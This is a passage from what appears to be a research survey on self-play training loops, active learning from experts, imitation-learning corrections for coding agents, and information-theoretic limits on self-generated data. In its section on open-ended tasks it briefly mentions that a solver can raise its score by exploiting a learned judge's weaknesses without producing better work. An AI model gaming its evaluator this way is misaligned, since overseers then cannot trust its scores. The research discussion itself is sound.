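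Even with the filter, many labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 of the proposer's problems from each of three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The pseudo-labels matched those answers 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, as the problems got harder. In a separate analysis that used Gemini as the checker, the figures were 71% and 49%.

The labels were still more accurate than the solver's individual answers. On the first round's problems, 79% of the labels were correct by GPT-4o's standard, compared with 48% of the untrained solver's answers. Training on the votes can therefore teach the solver to give in one attempt an answer it would otherwise reach only by voting over several. The wrong labels instead reinforce its common mistakes.

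### Four ways to find the correct answer

Later comparisons of self-play often focus on where the correct answers come from. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds them by running code. R-Zero takes a majority vote, as does the system in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) on maths problems. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer takes the answer from a document that the solver can't see. In *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, August 2026), the proposer collects evidence with a search tool and builds a question from it.

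These are the main results. The rows use different tests, so their scores can't be compared with one another.

| System | Source of correct answers | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Three coding and six maths tests | 40.2% | 50.4% | 48.6% for the best rival trained on human-written problems |
| R-Zero | Majority of ten answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven maths tests | 42.6% | 49.9% | 45.0% with an untrained proposer |
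| Self-Questioning Language Models | Majority of four answers | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 100 algebra problems | 44.0% | 60.0% | 55.3% when rewarded only for answer format |
| SPICE | A document hidden from the solver | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven maths and four general tests | 35.8% | 44.9% | 39.5% with R-Zero |
| SearchMaster | Evidence found by searching | Qwen3.5-9B | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.1% | 60.2% | 45.2% with simpler self-play |

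### Absolute Zero and running code

Every problem in Absolute Zero comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1, with 3 as the input and 10 as the output. The system can turn this into three tasks:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 10, find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 count as correct, because the checker runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
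- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The checker then tries it on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

One model both proposed and solved the tasks. The system accepted a task only if its program ran, used no software packages that could damage the computer, and gave the same output when run a second time. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the system showed the model a few of its own earlier tasks and required it to write something different.

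The answer comes from running the code, so common mistakes can't become labels. The proposer can also write programs whose output it can't predict.

The system trained only on these coding tasks but improved most in mathematics. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths tests. Zhao and colleagues report that models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

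The comparison with human-written data is closer than the headline result suggests. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6%, trained on 57,000 maths problems and started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero reached about 46.8% from the same model, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 46.7%. Self-play therefore matched the developer's standard post-training on these tests without any human-written problems, which is impressive, but it may have mostly brought out abilities that the base model already had.

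Larger coding models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when it trained on human-written maths problems.

### R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models

R-Zero needs no code runner, so it can use any problem with a short answer that a program can check. After three rounds on self-written maths problems, its 4-billion-weight solver did almost as well as the same model trained on a human-labelled maths dataset. Averaging the published scores on the seven maths tests gives 49.9% for R-Zero and 50.6% for the human data. Running R-Zero first and then training on the human data scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human data alone.

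The size of R-Zero's gain depends on who measured it. Three groups ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on the same seven sets of maths problems, though with some differences in scoring:

| Source of the results | Before | After R-Zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 42.6% | 49.9% | 7.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 40.3% | 45.0% | 4.7 points |
| *Questioning the Questions* (2026) | 46.2% | 49.1% | 2.9 points |

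Much of the disagreement is about the starting score. Base models often answer in the wrong format or keep writing after the answer, so small changes to the prompt or the grading can move their scores by several points. On GSM8K's school-level problems, Liu and colleagues measured 72.6% for the base model, while Huang and colleagues measured 87.8%. Both groups measured scores above 90% after training.

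In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues tested how much of the gain from training on self-written problems is just formatting. A person supplies only a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems with up to two variables. The proposer writes a problem, the solver answers it four times, and the majority answer becomes the label. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless the four answers are all the same or all different.

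As a control, the researchers ran the same system but rewarded the solver for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct. On algebra, this alone raised accuracy from 44.0% to 55.3%, about 70% of the gain from full self-play. Formatting mattered less on three-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.6% with the format reward and to 94.8% with majority voting. These figures are the best test scores each run reached during training, which makes every method look somewhat better than it is.

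One published example shows how voting can go wrong. The proposer wrote $384 \div (52 \times 2) + 7^3 - 111$. The solver worked out that $384 \div 104$ is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If most attempts had cut off the fraction the same way, training would have rewarded the mistake.

For programming, the system uses tests instead of voting. The proposer writes five tests with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share that its program passes. A 3-billion-weight coding model's accuracy on 123 competition problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%. Unlike in Absolute Zero, the model writes the expected outputs, so the tests can be wrong.

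It isn't clear how much training the proposer needs. The solver in *Self-Questioning Language Models* reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on algebra with an untrained proposer, close to the full system's scores. In R-Zero, problems from an untrained proposer produced a third of the maths gain for the 4-billion-weight model and two thirds for the 8-billion one. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train a proposer and instead refines problems from a frozen model.

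The variety of the problems may matter more than the skill of the model that writes them. When Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty, the problems were less varied than those written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less. Removing the penalty for repetition lowered R-Zero's maths score by 3.3 points, twice the loss from removing the filter.

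R-Zero also stops improving after a few rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran it for 15 rounds, and accuracy peaked in the fourth.

### SPICE and hidden documents

A model that invents problems from memory can't draw on facts it never learned. In SPICE, one model acts as both proposer and solver, and the proposer gets a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents. It writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Because the proposer can see the passage, its answers can be more reliable than the solver's.

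The questions change during training. Given a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, the proposer first asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Much later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to use the ratio of sizes and distances to work out how far away the star was. A stronger solver could do this without reading the passage.

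The proposer's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results over eight attempts, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of correct attempts:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

Liu and colleagues compared this with three other rewards while keeping the rest of the system the same. The middle columns below give the reward when 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the attempts succeed. For R-Zero's formula, an attempt succeeds if it agrees with the most common answer.

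| Proposer's reward | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 44.9% |
| R-Zero | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 43.6% |
| Same reward for any mixed result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 41.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40.7% |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost never gets right, and it did worst here. In the two best formulas, the reward peaks for problems that the solver gets right 50% of the time. The difference between those two is small and could be due to chance.

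The documents seem to help. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9% with them and 40.7% without. It also did slightly better than a version in which a much larger model, with 32 billion weights, wrote the questions. That version scored 43.0%, so the questions didn't need to come from a stronger model.

The four base models in the main experiment gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. The largest gain, for the Llama-based OctoThinker-8B, deserves some caution. SPICE's score for that model equals the best competing score to the decimal on seven of the eleven tests, which would be a remarkable coincidence, so the published table may contain a mistake. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base look more reliable, although part of the gain comes from its low starting score on GSM8K.

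### SearchMaster and evidence chains

SearchMaster applies self-play to questions that take several searches to answer. The proposer starts from a random document in a local database of about 15 million. It picks a person, place or fact, searches for a connected document, finds something new there and repeats the process. It then writes a question that should require the whole chain of evidence.

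A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the verifier. It checks that the question is valid, that the documents support the answer and that the chain makes sense. It also tries to answer the question from memory, and the system drops any question it gets right, as with the filter in *Iris*. The solver then makes eight attempts at the question with the search tools but without the chain, and the verifier compares each attempt with the proposer's answer.

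A question can have a 50% success rate and still need only one lucky search. SearchMaster therefore looks at the successful attempts and finds the smallest number of different searches that any of them used, $h_{\min}$. For questions that the solver answers on some attempts but not all, the proposer's reward, before any penalty, is

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8 \times \min\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10}, 1\right)$$

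If three successful attempts used 3, 6 and 9 searches, $h_{\min}$ is 3 and the reward is 0.44. Using the average would give 6 searches and a reward of 0.68, even though the solver had found a shortcut. When Tan and colleagues based the reward on the success rate instead, the questions came to need only two or three searches. With the new reward, they continued to need about eight to ten.

During training, the model also began to open documents far more often than it searched. In the worst cases, more than half of the extra openings were of documents it had already read. A penalty on the ratio of openings to searches stopped this.

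The largest gain from any of these systems was on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with its own document collection. Simpler self-play, which rewarded a 50% success rate, raised accuracy from 30.1% to 45.2%. The evidence chains, search-depth reward and penalty added another 15 points. The average gain on five tests that use the live web was about 10 points. A 27-billion-weight model improved from 51.3% to 62.5% across all six tests, so the method can help stronger models too.

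SearchMaster's solver mainly learned to search more effectively. Tan and colleagues found that the starting model could already use the tools correctly but searched ineffectively. Training used only 1,280 starting documents, far too few for new factual knowledge to explain the gains. The proposer also improved during training. According to a separate judge model, the share of its questions that required several documents rose from 46% to 79%, and the share of invalid questions fell from 16% to 6%.

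### Gains outside code and mathematics

Training on self-written maths problems also improves scores in other subjects, though by less than training on those subjects directly. After R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 26.3% to 31.2% on average across three general reasoning tests, one of which covers 285 academic disciplines. As with the maths scores, some of this gain could come from better formatting.

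The SPICE experiments give a more direct comparison, because Liu and colleagues trained the model on each type of document separately:

| Documents given to the proposer | Maths average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Maths only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Maths documents raised maths scores by 13 points and other scores by only 2. General documents raised scores on the general tests by 9 points and maths scores by 4. A loop confined to maths or code therefore probably misses much of the possible improvement in other subjects.

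A small amount of human data can also guide the proposer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) follows R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training. It keeps problems of medium difficulty from both the proposer and the human data.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

All the gains from self-play described so far are on questions with a definite answer. SPICE covers many subjects, but only by turning documents into multiple-choice questions or questions with short answers that a program can compare. If a solver writes ten poems about spring, all ten will differ, so a majority vote can't identify the best one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make R-Zero difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue.

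Self-Instruct is better evidence for open-ended tasks. After GPT-3 trained on its own instructions and responses, Wang, Kordi and colleagues tested it on 119 language tasks that it hadn't trained on. They scored its responses with ROUGE-L, which measures how far the wording overlaps with a reference response:

| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's human-made instruction data | 37.9 |
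| GPT-3 trained on its own instructions | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's version trained on human data | 40.8 |

The starting score was low because GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't know when to stop. Most of the gain probably came from learning to respond to an instruction at all, which a model can learn even if only about half of its training examples are correct. Once the model had this skill, self-written data added much less. Training on 50,000 human-made examples similar to the test gave a score of 49.5, and training on the self-written data beforehand raised it to 51.6. The researchers trained the model only once on the finished collection, so the experiment can't show whether repeated rounds would keep improving it.

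To go further, a system needs some way to judge open-ended work. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that systems for such tasks have usually trained the solver and verifier together on a fixed dataset, without a proposer. Newer designs try to combine all three roles. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that develops alongside the proposer and solver. But a learned judge has weaknesses, and a solver can raise its score by exploiting them without writing anything better. Partly to avoid this problem, Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero around running code.

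## What does a model gain by asking an expert?

An expert can supply information that a model can't find in documents or work out for itself. Each answer takes money or computing time, so research on asking is mostly about getting the largest improvement from the fewest answers. Experiments with programming agents suggest that an expert's help is more useful when it addresses situations that the model's own mistakes have created.

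### Choosing questions on a budget

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples an expert should label. Ideally, its next question would be

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \frac{\mathbb{E}[A(\theta_q)] - A(\theta)}{c(q)}$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the model's accuracy with its current weights, $\theta_q$ is its weights after training on the answer to $q$, and $c(q)$ is the cost of asking. The answer isn't known before asking, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the answers the expert might give. If a $2 question is expected to raise accuracy by 0.01 points and a $100 question by 0.2 points, the $2 question is the better choice, because it gains 0.005 points per dollar compared with 0.002.

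Computing exactly what a model gains by asking an expert would take a training run for every possible answer to every question. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) describes the usual substitutes, such as picking examples that the model is uncertain about, that several models disagree about, or that differ from one another. Jukić also found that when labels were scarce, text classifiers did better if training changed only a small set of added weights, especially when active learning had chosen the examples.

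Most active learning is pool-based, meaning the learner picks its questions from a large collection of unlabelled examples. A language model can also write its own questions, which lets it ask about examples nobody has collected, though some questions may make no sense. It can also attempt a task and have the expert correct the attempt.

### Disputed ads at Google

In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) used pool-based selection to train models that detect ads breaking Google's policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so experts who labelled 1,000 random ads would find fewer than ten examples. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), also at Google, studied ads that are offensive only beside a particular search query, which are also rare and expensive to label.

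Krause and Chang's process works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads.
2. A program groups similar ads, handling those labelled clickbait and those labelled harmless separately. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the model is probably confused.
3. In each overlap, the program finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it favours those that represent more of the collection.
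4. The program splits the experts' labels at random, using some to fine-tune the model and the others to test it.
5. The fine-tuned model starts the next round. The loop stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

The preference in step 3 avoids asking the expert twice for nearly the same answer. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents a general algorithm for choosing data that is both useful and varied, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the choice.

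Even experts disagree about some ads, so Krause and Chang didn't assume that each ad had a correct label. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two people each call 95% of ads harmless, they would agree on 90.5% by chance. Agreeing on 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.47.

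The comparison was with models trained on labels from crowd workers:

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels used for training | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Expert labels used for training | 400 to 450 | About 250 |
| Expert labels used for testing | About 250 | About 150 |
| Agreement among experts (kappa) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
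| 3.25-billion-weight model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-weight model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-weight model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-weight model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A few hundred expert labels therefore produced a much better classifier than 100,000 crowd labels, provided the model was large enough. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments above, the reduction was 220-fold to 400-fold.

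It isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing the ads well. The expert labels were more accurate, and about 40% of them marked a violation, compared with 5% of the crowd labels. The models trained on expert labels also had an advantage because their training and test ads were selected by the same process. Training another group of models on expert labels for randomly chosen ads would have separated these effects.

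### How small errors add up

When a task takes many steps, demonstrations by an expert may not cover the situations a learner gets itself into. Suppose a learner copies an expert driver and picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. The expert never drifts towards the edge of the road, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back from there. In the worst case, one mistake makes every later step wrong as well. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps in a task of $T$ steps is at most

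$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the model takes about 5 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no lasting effect. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

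1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task itself. In early rounds, the expert may take over at some steps.
3. For every situation that comes up, the expert states what it would have done.
4. A program adds these answers to all the earlier data and retrains the learner, which then makes new attempts.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert in effect says whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done instead.

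Ross and colleagues compare the two approaches using $J$, the total cost of a policy's mistakes over a task. For a learner $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$, copying demonstrations guarantees only that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is instead the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds, DAgger comes within a constant of this second bound. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of about 3, the second bound allows an extra cost of at most 0.3 in the 100-step example, compared with 10 for the first. But if some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

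These guarantees are weaker when no single policy does well in all the situations that the rounds produce, because $\varepsilon$ then stays high. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) cites a proof that DAgger may never settle on a policy with low error. People also find it hard to correct a learner in the middle of a task. *DART* (2017) adds that a robot may enter dangerous situations while it practises and needs retraining after every round of corrections.

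Quadratic growth isn't inevitable for plain imitation, either. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, as language models do in fine-tuning. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the difference between the learner's and the expert's behaviour over a whole task has a bound that shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't depend on the number of steps. This result assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly, which a small model imitating a large one may not be able to do.

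### Corrections for programming agents

Language-model agents seem especially prone to this problem, because each step's context includes everything the agent has written or read so far. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on software bugs that can take up to 80 turns to fix. It compared the histories of student models with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert they had learned to imitate. The histories diverged sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept drifting apart after that.

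In this method, the student starts work on a bug, and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to the 30th, and finishes the job. In one example, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. A program discards runs whose fix fails the software's tests and runs in which an agent kept repeating itself. The student trains only on the expert's part of each remaining run.

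These are the results for a 32-billion-weight student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The student had already trained on 2,000 expert runs:

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| With corrected runs, but training on the student's part too | 31.8% |

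Corrected runs therefore helped more than the same number of extra demonstrations, though the 4-point advantage amounts to only 20 problems. Training on the student's part of those runs removed nearly all the benefit. The student became much worse when it trained only on its own successful runs, so other loops that rely on a model's own successes may have the same problem.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original method. At each turn, chance decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, also writes the action it would take at every turn, and the student trains on those actions. On 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, the results were:

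| Training method | 4-billion-weight student | 8-billion-weight student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student acts first, then the teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone for the whole run and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. This worked poorly at first because the student soon got stuck, so the teacher was scoring tokens in runs that had no chance of success. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 13% of a smaller test set with on-policy distillation and 20% with turn-by-turn mixing.

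Imitating the teacher in any form accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained students. The untrained 4-billion-weight model submitted a fix for 52% of problems, but after fine-tuning on the teacher's runs it submitted one for 98%. Corrections added 4 to 6 points to the gain from demonstrations.

### *Socratic Students*

In both agent experiments, the program decided when the expert would step in. In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their own questions for a teacher. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the teacher was a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A student could ask five questions about a problem, and the teacher was told to help without giving away the answer.

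After each reply, the student attempted the problem five times. Its score was pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct. The training method uses this score to judge the questions:

1. The student writes several possible questions. In another version, a 30-billion-weight "peer" model writes them instead.
2. The teacher answers each one separately.
3. For every question and reply, the student attempts the problem five times with the conversation so far in its context, and a program records pass@5.
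4. The question that led to the best score joins the conversation, and the process repeats for the next turn.
5. The student is fine-tuned on the best questions, and direct preference optimization then trains it to favour them over the alternatives.

No person has to say what makes a good question. The researchers used problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't, with 2,000 maths problems from GSM8K and 100 programming problems for each student. They also tested a simple addition that needs no training, in which the student attempts the problem and the teacher comments on the attempt. In maths, this feedback worked best before the first question. These are Qwen's pass@5 scores in maths:

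| Method | Before asking | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 10.3% | 28.7% | 55.9% | 95.5% |
| Feedback first | About 32% | 51.2% | 80.6% | 95.5% |
| Feedback first, trained on its own questions | 34.8% | 70.6% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Feedback first, trained on the peer's questions | 33.0% | 78.0% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

The headline gain of 54.7 points is the rise in Mistral's maths score at turn 1, from 24.9% with plain questions to 79.6% with training and feedback. Feedback alone raised the score to 48.9%, which accounts for 24 of those points. By turn 5, training added 0.7 to 5.6 points over feedback alone, depending on the student and on who wrote the questions.

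In programming, the headline gain of 22.9 points also comes from Mistral at turn 1. Averaged across the turns, training added 5 to 7 points over feedback alone for Mistral, but no more than 1.4 for Qwen, a gain that could be due to chance.

Training therefore mainly reduces the number of questions the student needs to ask. The trained Qwen did as well in maths after two turns as the untrained one did after five turns of plain questions. But training used several teacher replies for every turn of every problem, so it is worthwhile only if the student goes on to ask for help many times.

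### What stays in the weights

The rise from 10.3% to 95.5% with plain questions came from text in the student's context, without any training, so the student would lose that gain when the conversation ended. Training the student's weights mostly taught it a better way to ask.

Before its first question, Qwen scored only slightly higher in maths with training (33% to 35%) than without it (about 32%), and the difference could be chance. It had feedback in both cases. Programming gives a cleaner comparison because the feedback came later. Before asking anything, Mistral scored 9.5% untrained, 10.8% after training on its own questions and 17.9% after training on the peer's. Mistral may have learned something about programming, as well as about asking, from the peer's questions.

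Even the student's skill at asking questions may be narrower than its test results suggest. The published algorithm tests the trained student on the same problems that supplied its training questions, so it may have partly learned which questions suit those problems.

The help did not depend entirely on the teacher's knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B acted as its own teacher, its maths scores rose almost as much as with the 72-billion-parameter teacher. Since the students had to give only a final answer when tested, the conversation may have helped mainly by giving them room to reason in steps.

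To retain what the teacher said, the model would also have to be trained on the replies. Self-distillation would suit this, with the conversation replacing the document that Shenfeld and colleagues used. *Socratic Students* doesn't include such a step.

### Stronger models and human experts

The experts in *Socratic Students* and the agent experiments were models, usually stronger ones, so the lasting gains come mostly from distillation. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* offers ordinary distillation, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing answers and reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Flash to imitate. Using the student's mistakes to guide distillation can make it more efficient, but the student still gets the skill from the teacher.

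Likewise, even with an error rate of zero, the bounds for DAgger guarantee only that the learner will do as well as the expert. To show that a student outperforms its teacher, an experiment would have to test both on the same new problems and account for the verifier's contribution. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the software's tests, so their student learned from the expert's successes rather than its typical work. A student could surpass its teacher this way, but much of the gain would be due to the tests.

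Imitating people also limits how much a model can improve. Google's models stopped improving while their agreement with the experts was still well below the experts' agreement with each other. But a person can add information that no model has. A chemist's answer might include a measurement that appears in no document, whereas a stronger model's answers mostly transfer existing knowledge to a cheaper model.

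Developers often use models for most of the labelling because human attention is usually the scarcer resource. *Tech Note on CLEAN* (2026), from the human rights group HRDAG, describes a search for complaint notices in millions of pages of Californian police records. Even asking a large language model about every page would cost too much, so two large models label examples and a small classifier learns from them to search the whole collection. However, the classifier can also learn any mistake the two models share.

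### Wrong answers and disagreements

A learner that imitates an expert also copies the expert's errors. Asking several experts the same question helps, but the learner can then label fewer questions. If each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. With a limit of 300 answers, the learner can get either 300 labels at 90% accuracy or 100 labels at 97%. If the experts share a misconception, the extra answers add little.

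Automatic checks don't catch every error. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiment with the 32-billion-weight student, 45 of the runs that passed the tests were repetitive, mostly because an agent had read files over and over before finding a fix. These were only 3.6% of the runs, but leaving them in the training data lowered the final score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

When experts disagree, the right response depends on why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous instructions, and by differences in values. Better training for annotators can fix misunderstandings, and clearer instructions can fix ambiguity. If the annotators' values differ, collecting more answers will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't produce a correct label, and training on the majority vote would teach the model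 the majority's values as if they were facts.

### Questions an expert can't answer

A loop that selects questions by the model's uncertainty will send experts some questions that nobody can answer. Experts need a way to decline these, because a forced guess would become a training label. Even a declined question uses up some of the budget, though.

Lauffer and colleagues' expert often failed on hard problems. On their first set of bugs, 62% of the corrected runs ended in a working fix, so each usable example took about 1.6 runs. On a second, harder set, only 12% did, so each example took more than eight runs. Discarding the failures also changes what the student learns. *LLM4Cov* (2026) cites research in which keeping only successful runs gave too much weight to easy cases, and training on parts of the failed runs improved agents.

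An expert who can solve a problem may still be unable to explain it. When Ambati and colleagues tried smaller teachers in programming, they used only problems that a 14-billion-parameter teacher could solve. Qwen2.5-7B still did worse on these problems after getting that teacher's advice than before asking.

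## Can data that comes from the model itself teach it anything new?

A model can't learn a fact from its own writing if neither its weights nor anything else in the acquisition loop contains that fact. It can get better at using the information already in its weights, and a verifier or a document can supply information the weights lack. Researchers still disagree about how much a model can improve this way, including whether reinforcement learning gives it new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

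### The data-processing argument

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. The new training data depend only on the model's current weights and on chance, and training uses nothing else.
2. Neither computation nor chance can add information about the world.
3. The new model therefore can't contain more information about the world than the old one.

The second step is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it by treating the loop as a chain:

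$$X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$$

Here $X$ stands for the facts that matter to the task, $Z_t$ for the weights in round $t$, and $D_t$ for the data the model writes. Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. It follows that

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose two candidates had an even chance of winning a village election, and a model's weights favour the true winner with probability 0.8. The weights then contain 0.28 bits of information about the result, of a possible 1. If the model writes an article that names its favoured candidate with probability 0.9, a successor that learns only from that article will name the true winner 74% of the time and contain 0.17 bits. A thousand such articles would give the successor about 0.28 bits, but no number of them could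 give it more than the original model had.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add that a loop in which each model copies its predecessor does not steer the models toward improvement. A successor that learns its predecessor's output perfectly behaves exactly like it. If training is imperfect, the successor behaves differently, but nothing in the loop makes the change more likely to help than to harm.

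Li, Sun and Deng saw this kind of drift in a judge model that made up its own grading criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The outputs it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly everything.

### Facts and skills

The argument is sound for facts that weren't in the model's training data. A model whose pre-training ended before an election can't learn the result from text it generates, however capable it is.

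It proves much less about skills, because mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, so for such an observer, a champion's knowledge adds nothing to the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human games. Similarly, a theorem follows from its axioms, so its proof contains no new information in this sense, even if mathematicians needed a century to find it.

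Finzi and colleagues tested how much a limited learner can gain from computation alone. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a fixed rule updates it based on its state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models soon had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, they made no progress. Under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the same amount of computation can produce something worth learning, a trivial pattern or noise.

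None of this contradicts the theorem. Zenil and colleagues accept that a learner with finite resources may be unable to use information it already has, and that a different search procedure can make that information usable.

### Information from a verifier or a document

The first step of the argument fails if anything from outside the model affects training. With an outside signal $S$, such as a verifier's verdicts or a web page, Li, Sun and Deng show that the limit becomes

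$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

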